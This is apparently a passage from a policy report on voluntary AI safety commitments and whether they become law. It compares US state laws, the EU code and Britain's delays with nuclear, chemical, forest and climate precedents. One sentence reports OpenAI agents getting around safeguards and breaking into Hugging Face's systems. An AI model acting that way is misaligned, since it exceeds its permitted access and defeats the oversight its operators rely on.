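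Lobbying is harder to assess because the industry was divided. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had more than $100 million to spend against strict AI rules. Brockman later signed the accord for OpenAI. Anthropic, which also signed, gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports regulation. Two weeks before the accord, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described executives asking for rules that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to provide. Companies can sincerely want regulation in general and still fight each bill that would bind them. A pledge helps them do both, which is why Malhotra and colleagues treat voluntary programs as a source of corporate power in their own right.

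Deadlock is the simplest explanation for what happened in September. The parties disagreed about state laws and about who should have the power to stop a model, and an election was a few weeks away. Johnson told reporters that consensus had been "elusive", according to Duball. The accord may have made the deadlock easier for politicians to tolerate, because those with no law to offer could point to the accord instead. This is a weaker form of displacement than critics usually mean, but it could last for years.

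So far, though, the accord has not stopped lawmakers from writing bills. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer in early December, describes three proposals. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest, since it contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies get approval before they release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. All three go well beyond the accord, contrary to the displacement argument.

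The companies did not assume they were safe from regulation either. Three days after the signing, Gold (2026) wrote in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic-controlled Congress. If they were already worried about that in September, the threat of regulation may have led to the pledge, as in Maxwell and colleagues' model. That would make displacement harder to detect, since companies would make their biggest promises when a law was most likely.

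### From "until" to "may"

The 2023 White House commitments include a clause saying that companies intend them to last only until regulation replaces them. The clause sets no date, so it also allows the commitments to substitute for regulation indefinitely.

Later events give some support to both sides. President Biden's executive order followed three months later, so the pledge did not keep the government from acting. But Congress passed no law to replace the pledge, and once President Trump revoked the order, only the voluntary promises remained at the federal level. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* warns that treating such promises as permanent could lead to a decade of voluntary commitments without enforceable accountability.

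The 2026 accord is more cautious about law than the 2023 text, in which companies described their promises as temporary. The 2026 signers wrote only that over time it "may make sense" to turn their steps into laws or regulations. The difference probably reflects the change of president more than any effect of the earlier pledge, because Trump opposes federal legislation and Biden did not.

### What voters want

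Voluntary pledges do not seem to have satisfied the public, since support for binding rules is not low. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely American voters to choose between approaches to the most advanced AI (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026).

| Choice | Binding or government-led | Voluntary, company-led or none |
|---|---|---|
| Required or voluntary government review of the most capable models | 65% | 22% |
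| Government-led or company-led safety standards | 62% | 24% |
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |

Democrats and Republicans supported government-led standards at similar rates, 67% and 61%. Young people were less sure, and only half of voters under 35 preferred required review. Just 16% of voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI, the question on which Cruz and the Democrats disagreed.

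Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings of the question. Respondents came from online panels that people choose to join, so they may differ from other voters, although the institute weighted its results to match the electorate. Answering a survey question is also easier than basing a vote on the issue, and a majority can want a law for years without getting one if it chooses its representatives for other reasons.

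The poll came after three years of AI pledges, so the pledges had clearly not removed the demand for rules, though demand could have been higher without them. The poll preceded the August framework and the September accord, so it cannot show how either affected opinion. Asking the same question again would help, but with a margin of error of 4.2 points in each poll, support for required review would have to fall by about six points before the change could be distinguished from sampling error. Even then, opinion might have moved for other reasons, such as the hacking incidents. A better test would be to tell a random half of respondents about the accord before asking the question.

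Officials' views may matter more than voters', because a few dozen officials and legislators decide whether a bill advances. In Malhotra and colleagues' experiments, voluntary programs also reduced officials' support for regulation. A pledge could therefore displace a law that most voters wanted, even if it persuaded only those officials and legislators that the law was unnecessary.

### Britain's missing AI bill

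In Britain, Labour promised binding rules on AI in its 2024 manifesto. After winning the election, it said in that July's King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", but the speech included no AI bill.

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said at a Financial Times conference that the voluntary agreements on testing were working and that a bill the following year would make them legally binding. The bill would also make the AI Safety Institute independent of the government. Defenders of soft law hope that voluntary pledges will lead to binding law in this way.

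In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration and partly because they feared regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. By June, the paper reported, Kyle wanted a larger bill that also covered copyright, which would take at least another year. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee was still calling for a dedicated AI bill.

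Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since given a new reason to delay a British AI bill. In December 2026, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* reported that he wanted international principles to come first. He hopes to negotiate them as the Manchester Compact during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

The delay began two years before anyone proposed the Compact, so the Compact cannot have caused it. Relations with Washington, the hope of investment and the dispute over copyright are better explanations. The Compact could still prolong the delay, which would be unusual because the pledge that might displace the law does not exist yet.

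Britain has reasons to start with an international agreement. Most of the leading developers are American, and a company that disliked a British law could keep its newest models out of Britain. A law that followed an international text would also be less likely to need rewriting. But the government has set no date after which it would legislate without an agreement. The United States and China have so far signed only broad declarations together, and a text that both would accept might contain too little to guide a British law. An open-ended wait is also hard to reconcile with Burnham's warning, when announcing the Compact, that AI might soon reach a point at which it improves itself without human direction.

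Britain could also legislate at home while seeking an international agreement. Kyle's original bill would have legally required companies to honour testing agreements that several of them had already accepted, and Parliament could pass such a law whatever the rest of the G20 decides. If it did so before the G20 summit, Burnham could ask other governments to adopt a rule that Britain already applied.

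## When non-binding commitments have become law

Governments first dealt with nuclear accident warnings and the trade in dangerous pesticides through voluntary guidelines, and later through treaties. Defenders of AI pledges hope these will also become binding, but their most famous precedent, the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, influenced politics without ever becoming a treaty. Since 2025, defenders have also been able to cite rules on AI itself. The European Union and several American states now expect developers to have safety frameworks much like the ones companies promised at Seoul.

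### The Helsinki Final Act

The United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and every European country except Albania and Andorra signed the Final Act. The Soviet government mainly wanted the West to accept Europe's postwar borders, and Western European governments insisted on human rights provisions in return. The signers promised to respect freedom of thought, conscience and religion, but also not to intervene in one another's internal affairs. LeBlanc (2002), in a review of *The Helsinki Effect*, recalled that people widely expected non-intervention to take precedence if the two principles conflicted.

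Thomas (2001) argues in *The Helsinki Effect* that the non-binding Helsinki Final Act of 1975 gave opposition groups a common platform and changed what East and West negotiated about. The signers had agreed to publish the text at home, so Soviet newspapers printed it and citizens could read what their government had promised. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group. They collected evidence of abuses, such as the mistreatment of political prisoners and religious believers, and sent it to the governments that had signed. In January 1977 about 240 people in Czechoslovakia signed Charter 77, a declaration asking their government to keep its human rights promises.

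These groups needed allies abroad. Millicent Fenwick, an American congresswoman who had met dissidents in Moscow, persuaded Congress to set up a commission to monitor compliance, despite resistance from the Ford administration. The signers had also agreed to hold conferences to review progress. At the first, in Belgrade in 1977, the American delegate Arthur Goldberg raised individual cases, which diplomats had usually avoided. Further conferences followed in Madrid and Vienna. By the end of the Vienna meeting in January 1989, the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev had freed many political prisoners and stopped jamming foreign radio stations. The participants also agreed that any of them could ask another about a human rights case and expect an answer.

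Judged by Soviet compliance, the Helsinki Final Act still looked like a failure seven years after it was signed. Soviet police arrested Yuri Orlov in 1977, a court sentenced him to seven years in a labor camp, and the Moscow Helsinki Group disbanded in 1982 with most of its members in prison or exile.

Historians disagree about how much the Act contributed to the end of communist rule. Michael Cotey Morgan's largely sympathetic history of the Act concludes that it did not cause the end of the Cold War. *The Final Act*, the Kirk Center's review of the book, argues that even Morgan gives ideas too much weight, and cites a contemporary complaint that the accords legitimized Soviet control of Eastern Europe. Communist economies were failing, and in 1989 Gorbachev chose not to send troops to save allied governments. Albania had refused to sign the Act and its communists still lost power by 1992,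 but events in neighboring countries probably hastened their fall.

Some of the activists' leverage came from binding law. Charter 77 relied on two UN human rights covenants that legally bound Czechoslovakia, as well as on the Final Act. The Act clearly helped dissidents organize and find an audience abroad, but it is much harder to show that it shortened communist rule.

The Helsinki Final Act's legal status never changed. Its signers kept meeting, added more precise promises and in 1995 turned their conference into a permanent organization, the OSCE, all by political agreement. On Abbott and colleagues' three scales, precision and delegation rose while legal obligation stayed low.

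### Nuclear accidents

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the International Atomic Energy Agency issued voluntary guidelines on which accidents countries should report to their neighbors and how they could help one another. The guidelines did little good when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident two days later, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power plant.

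The IAEA's board took up the problem on 21 May, and government experts drafted one agreement on notification and another on assistance that summer. The IAEA printed the earlier guidelines next to the working drafts in its collection of documents from the negotiations. Governments adopted both conventions on 26 September, five months after the accident. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) entered into force a month later and now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

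Governments could move this fast partly because they agreed to so little. Only three states had to accept the notification convention before it took effect, and its main duty is to share information. A country must report an accident if radioactive material might cross a border and could matter for another country's safety, but the country where the accident happened is the first to judge whether it meets that test. The duty does not cover nuclear weapons accidents, which countries can choose to report, and there is no penalty for failing to report.

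### Pesticides and chemicals

Voluntary commitments on trade in hazardous chemicals took much longer to become law. PesticideInfo's *International Treaties & Controls*, a campaign group's account, describes farmers and workers organizing against pesticide imports in the early 1980s, especially in poorer countries. The 1984 Bhopal disaster added to the pressure. In 1985 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted a voluntary code on pesticides, and in 1987 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) issued guidelines on trade in chemicals.

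In 1989 the two organizations added a procedure called prior informed consent. Countries that import a chemical banned or severely restricted elsewhere receive information about it and decide whether to accept further shipments. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments called for a binding version by 2000. According to the secretariat of the Rotterdam Convention, they began negotiating in March 1996 and finished two years later. They signed the convention in September 1998 and ran its procedure voluntarily until the convention entered into force in 2004, 15 years after the original voluntary procedure began.

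This treaty almost certainly grew out of the voluntary procedure and the two earlier texts, which its negotiators acknowledged in the preamble published by UNEP. The political scientist Peter Hough describes the treaty as making one article of the FAO code legally binding. By the time talks began, officials had run the procedure for several years and knew which parts worked.

But treaty status did not remove every obstacle. The parties add chemicals to the main list by consensus, so a few countries have repeatedly been able to keep chrysotile asbestos off it. The parties did not agree on a committee to deal with violations until 2019.

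### The forest principles

The governments that called for a binding chemicals treaty in Rio failed to agree there on one for forests. The United States and several other rich countries wanted a forest convention. Malaysia, India and other developing countries regarded forests as a national resource and asked who would pay them for leaving trees standing. The governments compromised on a set of forest principles whose official title begins "Non-legally binding".

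Governments have discussed forests in a series of UN bodies since 1995 and adopted a second non-binding text in 2007, but these meetings have evidently not been enough to produce a global forest treaty. In 2023 the EU passed its own law barring the sale of certain goods from recently deforested land, but has since postponed applying it.

| | Who pressed for action | Regular meetings | Sudden shock | Usable draft | Result |
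|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki Final Act | Dissidents and Western governments | Yes | None | No treaty planned | Political pressure but no treaty |
| Nuclear accidents | Mostly governments | Through the IAEA | Chernobyl | Yes | Treaty in force six months after the accident |
| Hazardous chemicals | Campaigners and importing countries | Through UN bodies | Bhopal, before the first code | Yes, with years of practice | Treaty in force after 15 years |
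| Forests | Campaigners and some rich countries | Yes | None | No, since the main disputes remained | Still voluntary |

Four well-known cases cannot establish what causes non-binding commitments to become law, but both successful treaties grew from a text that officials could adapt. Both mostly require countries to share information, although the Rotterdam Convention also makes exporters respect an importer's refusal. A forest treaty, by contrast, would have limited what countries could do with valuable land. If AI follows this pattern, duties to publish and report are likely to become law sooner than a duty to hold back a dangerous model.

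### From Seoul to the EU code of practice

The Seoul commitments cannot have shaped the EU's AI Act, because EU governments gave the act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day companies announced the commitments. The act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act left much of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted over the following year.

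The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each developer to adopt a safety framework with defined levels of risk. The developer must estimate when its models will reach the next level and describe the safeguards it would then need. It must complete the framework at least two weeks before releasing a model, give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, and review the framework at least once a year. The review must cover any failures to follow the framework. The Seoul commitments had no comparable requirements.

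The code also keeps a version of the strictest Seoul commitment. A company may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, though it still chooses the criteria. Samwald and colleagues expect signers to match the state of the art in most cases, so a better method at one company can raise the standard the others have to meet.

Some of the code's wording is close to that of the Seoul commitments. In Seoul, companies promised to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing risks. Under the code, a company describes "whether and, if so, by what process" outsiders influence its decision to proceed with a model. The resemblance suggests that the drafters worked from the Seoul text or from company frameworks based on it.

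The code's drafters refer to the summits and related talks more generally. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) cites the G7's Hiroshima code and the interim scientific report that followed Bletchley, along with "industry best practice", to explain its selection of risks. The final code mentions the network of safety institutes that governments agreed on at Seoul. Bengio, who led the scientific report, chaired one of the groups that wrote the code. The AI Act itself requires the drafters to take international approaches into account.

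The code is still soft law. In a statement on a site run by the Future of Life Institute, the code's chairs call it "a voluntary tool" for complying with the act. Meta, which had signed at Seoul, refused to sign the code, but it must still meet the act's requirements in some other way. Following the code does not prove that a company complies with the act.

### California and New York

California's route began before Seoul, in February 2024, when State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep models that posed an unreasonable risk off the market. After it passed the State Assembly that August, Wiener's office quoted him as saying that it put into law "commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made".

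Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought it could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest models. He was in effect criticizing binding legislation as theater. Newsom then asked a group of experts for recommendations. Wiener used their report in a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

In *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that, to satisfy opponents, lawmakers had dropped independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. The main remaining duty was to publish a safety framework, which most leading developers had already committed to doing.

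New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on developers releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, and the state amended it in 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* no longer lists that ban among the duties, and the law firm describes New York's and California's framework requirements as identical.

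| | Seoul commitments | EU code | California's SB 53 | New York's amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | Voluntary way to comply with a binding act | Binding | Binding, with enforcement from January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Published | Given to the AI Office in full | Published, with redactions allowed | Published |
| Who sets risk thresholds | The company | The company, with reasons | The company | The company |
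| If risks stay too high | Do not develop or deploy | Proceed only if the company finds the risks acceptable | Follow the company's own framework | Follow the company's own framework |
| Reporting serious incidents | No deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | None | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

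For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion in the EU. In California it would be $1 million per violation, or 0.002% of revenue, so bad publicity might worry the company more than the fine.

In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework now breaks the law, as does one that makes a materially false statement about following it. But the developer can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, without breaking the law. The law also gives companies a reason to make fewer definite promises, since vague ones are harder to enforce.

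### Did lawmakers copy Seoul or the companies?

In the findings at the start of the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lawmakers credit the major developers with making safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but add that not all developers report consistently enough to protect the public. The lawmakers named this corporate practice and did not use the word "Seoul" anywhere in the bill, whereas negotiators of the Rotterdam Convention named the voluntary international procedure they were turning into law.

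The bill's supporters talked more about pledges. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener said that SB 53 "codifies" voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models and establish safety protocols. Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that cosponsored the bill, made the same point, but neither named a summit. The promise to establish protocols fits the Seoul commitments better than the 2023 White House ones, which covered testing but did not require a safety framework.

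The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act made a similar argument. Gounardes (2025) noted in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* that many companies had promised safety plans but that no law required them. Alex Bores, the bill's State Assembly sponsor, told CNBC that "all the RAISE Act does is put those commitments into law", according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*.

Voluntary signatures also helped the sponsors answer claims that the rules were unworkable, because a company that had publicly accepted a practice elsewhere would find it hard to call the same practice impossible in New York. In the New York State Senate's *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (2025), Gounardes and Bores cited the decision by Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others to sign the EU code as proof that developers could comply with similar rules in the state.

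SB 1047 is the best evidence that legislators could have copied the companies' frameworks without the Seoul summit. Wiener introduced the bill three months before the summit, when lawmakers already had two published frameworks to study. The California committee named SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the experts' report as inspirations for SB 53, but not the Seoul commitments.

The Seoul commitments probably still made the laws easier to pass, because their deadline seems to have prompted several companies to publish frameworks when they did. Without that deadline, lawmakers would have had a weaker case for calling frameworks normal industry practice. Supporters of SB 53 made this argument in a letter quoted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), calling the bill's requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing".

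That sentence also supports the skeptics, because a law that requires less than companies already do has little depth on the day it passes. Such a law is useful because it keeps careful companies from backsliding and brings the others up to their level. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn voluntary commitments into public accountability that officials can monitor and enforce.

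The EU code is the better example of an international norm becoming law, since its drafters had to consider international approaches and cited several. The American laws are better described as domestic laws that, like the Seoul commitments, grew out of the frameworks Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2023. Unlike the Rotterdam Convention, neither the EU code nor the American laws create obligations between countries. California could repeal SB 53 without breaking an international promise, and Congress could override it.

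Domestic laws can still spread a norm as lawmakers borrow from one another. California's committee looked to Europe, and New York rewrote its law to match California's. In 2026 Illinois went further by requiring outside safety auditors, which California had given up requiring. Wiener's office calls it the first American law to do so. If more governments follow, they may eventually have enough common rules to base a treaty on. The ministers who promised shared AI risk thresholds at Seoul lacked the common rules that nuclear and chemical negotiators had.

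### Lawmakers ask for another pledge

On 3 September 2026, five sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws asked AI companies for a new voluntary agreement. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, linked the request to reports that OpenAI agents had got around safeguards and broken into Hugging Face's systems. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on all frontier developers to agree on a pace of development that outsiders could verify, until progress on safety overtook progress on capabilities.

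They wrote that they did not see this as "a replacement for robust actions" by governments, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. So they did not see voluntary and binding rules as competing, even though they had seen industry groups fight their bills. They were also asking for something their own laws do not require. California and New York had required developers to publish a framework, but neither state's law sets a common point at which developers must slow down or stop. The six companies that signed the White House accord later that month did not agree on one either.

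## What the Paris climate agreement shows about pledge and review

The Paris Agreement, adopted in December 2015, is the largest test so far of pledge and review, a system in which each party sets its own target and others periodically examine its progress. Nearly every country joined, and most still submit new targets, though often late. But the targets are too weak to meet the countries' agreed goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C.

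### How the agreement works

The Paris Agreement is a treaty, but most of its binding duties concern procedure. Every five years each party must submit a climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution. It must also report regularly on its emissions and its progress. Each party chooses its own target and must take measures aimed at meeting it, but missing the target does not in itself break the treaty. Countries also agreed that each new target would go further than the last, although nobody has the power to reject one that doesn't.

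Experts review each country's reports, check its progress toward its target and point out "areas of improvement". The country then takes questions from other governments. Every five years, starting in 2023, the parties also assess their collective progress in a global stocktake, which is meant to inform the next round of targets. A compliance committee can help a country that falls behind on its duties but cannot punish it. Chayes and Chayes recommended a similar approach of openness, help and repeated requests for an explanation.

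### The record after ten years

Countries were slow to submit their latest targets, even though doing so is one of the treaty's few firm duties. About 95% missed the February 2025 deadline, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP*, and by September only 64 parties had submitted or announced a new plan. Another 53 submitted theirs in November, around the annual UN climate conference, and the total reached 128 by the end of the year, according to the UN Development Programme. The approaching conference seems to have prompted more governments to submit targets than the deadline did.

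The International Energy Agency's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* compared the new targets with the previous round and found that they do not speed up the cuts. For example, a country that promised to cut emissions by 2% a year until 2030, and now promises the same until 2035, is aiming for a lower level of emissions but is not cutting them any faster.

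Projected warming has fallen since 2015. Scientists then thought the planet could warm by as much as 5°C, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) projected 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges, Apelblat (2026) reported in *‘Overshoot is not surrender’*. Comparing these figures with 5°C exaggerates the improvement, because 5°C was the top of a range. According to GreentechLead's *UNFCCC report shows global emissions could fall 12% by 2035*, the UN's climate secretariat says that emissions were projected before the agreement to rise by 20% to 48% by 2035, whereas the latest pledges imply a fall of about 12% from 2019 levels.

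UNEP also estimated how far the pledges fall short of what is needed. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints its summary.

| Cut in global emissions from 2025 levels | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| If countries fully carry out their new pledges | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| For a two-in-three chance of staying below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| To return to 1.5°C by 2100 after the smallest overshoot still possible | 18% | 45% |

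Weak pledges explain more of this shortfall than broken ones. Current policies would take the world 0.8°C past the 2°C limit. Keeping every pledge would remove only 0.2°C of that, and the other 0.6°C comes from targets that were too weak. Many countries are not on course to meet their targets. In a summary of the UNEP report, the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj wrote that those on course typically chose targets much weaker than what current trends would have achieved anyway (Rogelj (2026)). Downs and colleagues had warned about this kind of compliance 30 years earlier.

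The United States has left the agreement twice. President Trump announced the first withdrawal in 2017, it took effect in November 2020, and President Biden rejoined a few months later. Trump began the second withdrawal on returning to office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) estimated that the second withdrawal would add about 0.1°C to projected warming. The agreement has survived both departures, since most other countries went on submitting targets, but none of its procedures could keep the world's second-largest emitter from leaving.

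### The agreement or cheaper solar panels?

Global emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year after that. Had the earlier rate continued, emissions in 2025 would have been about 8% higher, or roughly 5 billion tonnes. The agreement explains at most part of this difference, because the period also included a pandemic and a boom in cheap renewable energy.

Solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts of 2015. Solar panels had been getting cheaper for decades before the agreement, helped by German subsidies and Chinese factories. A country can save money by installing them regardless of what it has pledged. Some of the fall in projected warming therefore comes from correcting old forecasts that were too pessimistic about technology.

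The agreement may be partly responsible for the low prices, if it convinced manufacturers that demand would last. UNEP credits it with a key role in lowering the projections and spurring renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). Bill Hare, head of the think tank Climate Analytics, told Inside Climate News that it "helped steer countries' policies and public expectations". UNEP also finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but governments might have adopted many of those policies without a treaty. Since almost every country joined, nobody can say with confidence how much of the slowdown the agreement caused.

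The effect on governments' written plans is easier to see. Of the 64 parties that had submitted new plans by the end of September 2025, 88% said the global stocktake had informed their plans, according to the UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025). But governments have an obvious reason to say so, and the plans were still too weak.

### A laboratory version

A laboratory experiment can provide the comparison that the real world lacks. In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) had 195 students in Germany play a game in 39 groups of five. Each player started with 5 black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, and could keep them or contribute them to the group. Black chips represented cheap ways of cutting emissions and red chips expensive ones, although the instructions did not mention the climate.

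Each of the five players received €0.05 for every chip contributed, of either color. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, a "catastrophe" was certain and each player lost €20. Each chip above 50 lowered the risk by 2 percentage points, until it reached zero at 100. Each group had only 25 black chips, so players could not avoid catastrophe without giving up some of the expensive ones.

Above 50 chips, the reduction in risk from one more red chip was worth €0.40 to each player (2% of €20), and the chip brought each player €0.45 in total. The group gained €2.25, but the contributor gave up €1 to get back €0.45. The players did best as a group when everyone contributed, but each could earn more by keeping their own chips, as in Downs and colleagues' model of tariff cuts.

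The players first chose a group target, then each pledged a number of chips and contributed in two rounds. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. In some groups the players also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient) after the pledges, between the two rounds of contributions, or at the end. The grades had no effect on anyone's money.

Review raised what players promised more than what they gave. Players who knew they would be graded, either after the pledges or at the end, proposed group targets about 13 chips higher than the 79 proposed without review, and pledges rose too. Contributions rose noticeably only when the grading came at the end. That increase, of 19%, cut the average risk of catastrophe from 84% to 62%, but its statistical significance was borderline. Since those grades came too late to affect contributions, players must have been responding to the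 prospect of being judged.

| Chips the group contributed | Number of groups | Average target | Average total pledged | Average number of free riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 or more | 11 | 93.6 | 91.4 | 0.09 |
| Between 50 and 75 | 22 | 91.4 | 84.6 | 0.41 |
| 50 or fewer | 6 | 85.3 | 74.5 | 1.66 |

Even the groups that made catastrophe certain had pledged about 75 chips on average. They differed most from the other groups in their number of free riders, whom Barrett and Dannenberg define as players who gave five chips or fewer in the first round. When the other players saw these low contributions, they gave less in the second round. Players judged one another by conduct when they could. A large pledge did not improve a player's grade between rounds, and it lowered the grade at the end, because players who pledged a lot had often given less than they promised.

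The players were students who played once for a few euros, while governments meet year after year and answer to voters. In other ways the game was easier than real negotiations. It had only five players, and everyone could see exactly what the others had contributed, whereas countries state their climate targets in different terms that are hard to compare. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that review did harm, and they recommended keeping it but adding other measures, such as agreements on particular gases and technologies.

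The game also helps to explain the agreement's record. Cheaper solar panels turned some expensive contributions (the game's red chips) into cheap ones (its black chips), and countries contributed more. We can learn little from that increase about whether review can get countries to make expensive contributions.

### Does criticism from abroad work?

The agreement has no penalties, so its supporters rely partly on naming and shaming, in which countries publicly criticize others that break their word. In a survey of more than 800 people registered for UN climate conferences, 77% supported using the agreement's reports to compare countries for this purpose, and 57% expected a substantial effect, according to UC San Diego. The respondents are experienced diplomats and scientists, but they also have a professional interest in the process.

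Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (2022), tested the idea on American voters. In their main experiment, 2,884 adults read about a future in which the United States had joined the agreement and pledged to cut emissions by 25%. Depending on the version they read, the government then did nothing, cut emissions by 5%, or made the full 25% cut. Half the respondents also read that many countries had said the United States should be ashamed of itself.

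| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25% | 73% | 70% |

Without criticism from abroad, a government could do a fifth of what it promised and still get most of the credit. Keeping the whole promise instead of part of it raised approval by only 9 points. If other countries criticized the government only when it fell short, keeping the promise raised approval by about 30 points.

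Criticism made almost no difference when the government had done nothing, because most people already disapproved. A government that had done a little could reduce its loss of approval from 22 points to 8 by apologizing and promising to do more. Telling other countries not to meddle did not help much. Criticism of the 5% cut lowered approval by 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans.

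These results probably overstate the effect in practice, because many voters never hear what foreign governments say. The results are still encouraging for AI pledges, where partial compliance is common. A company that publishes a safety framework but leaves out its risk limits resembles the government that cut emissions by 5%. But Tingley and Tomz told respondents exactly how far the government had fallen short, and nobody can yet measure an AI company's shortfall as precisely.

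### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, has the nearest thing to a review system for AI. Three days before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, it launched a system, requested by the G7, for organizations to report how they apply the Hiroshima code of conduct. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* is built around the code's 11 actions. The questionnaire covers seven areas, including how an organization identifies risks, protects information, marks AI-made content and governs itself, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

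Any organization that develops, provides or uses advanced AI can take part. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) names 13 companies that agreed to report at the start, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Japanese companies such as Fujitsu and NTT. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers are not on the list. OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first reports, from 19 organizations, and the first round eventually produced 25 reports. Some came from advisory firms and research or educational institutions, which have little to say about the risks of training a frontier model.

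The OECD publishes the answers in full but does not certify them, and the framework has no equivalent of the climate agreement's expert review. EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* reports that the OECD's analysis of the first round found many organizations developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, but that finding is based on what the organizations wrote about themselves.

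The OECD released a second version of the framework in June 2026. The OECD invites organizations to update their reports every year, and its next analysis will include those that submitted by 1 September (OECD (2026)). Organizations can skip a year without breaking any rule. The questionnaire mainly covers existing practices, so a company can answer every question without setting a target that anyone could hold it to later.

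### What is harder and easier for AI

Climate reviewers can express nearly everything in one unit, tonnes of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases. AI has no such unit, and even days of testing are hard to compare, because ten days at one company may reveal more than thirty at another. AI reviewers would have to use several rough measures and accept that companies will concentrate on whatever is measured.

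Countries also compile inventories of their emissions, source by source. No public inventory lists every frontier model, and the most important omissions are the models that companies use only internally. Without one, a company could report carefully on the models it sells and leave out a more dangerous one that it has not released.

The review cycle would need to be much shorter for AI. If governments had started a five-year cycle at Bletchley in 2023, they would not review the first promises until 2028, long after the models covered by those promises had become out of date.

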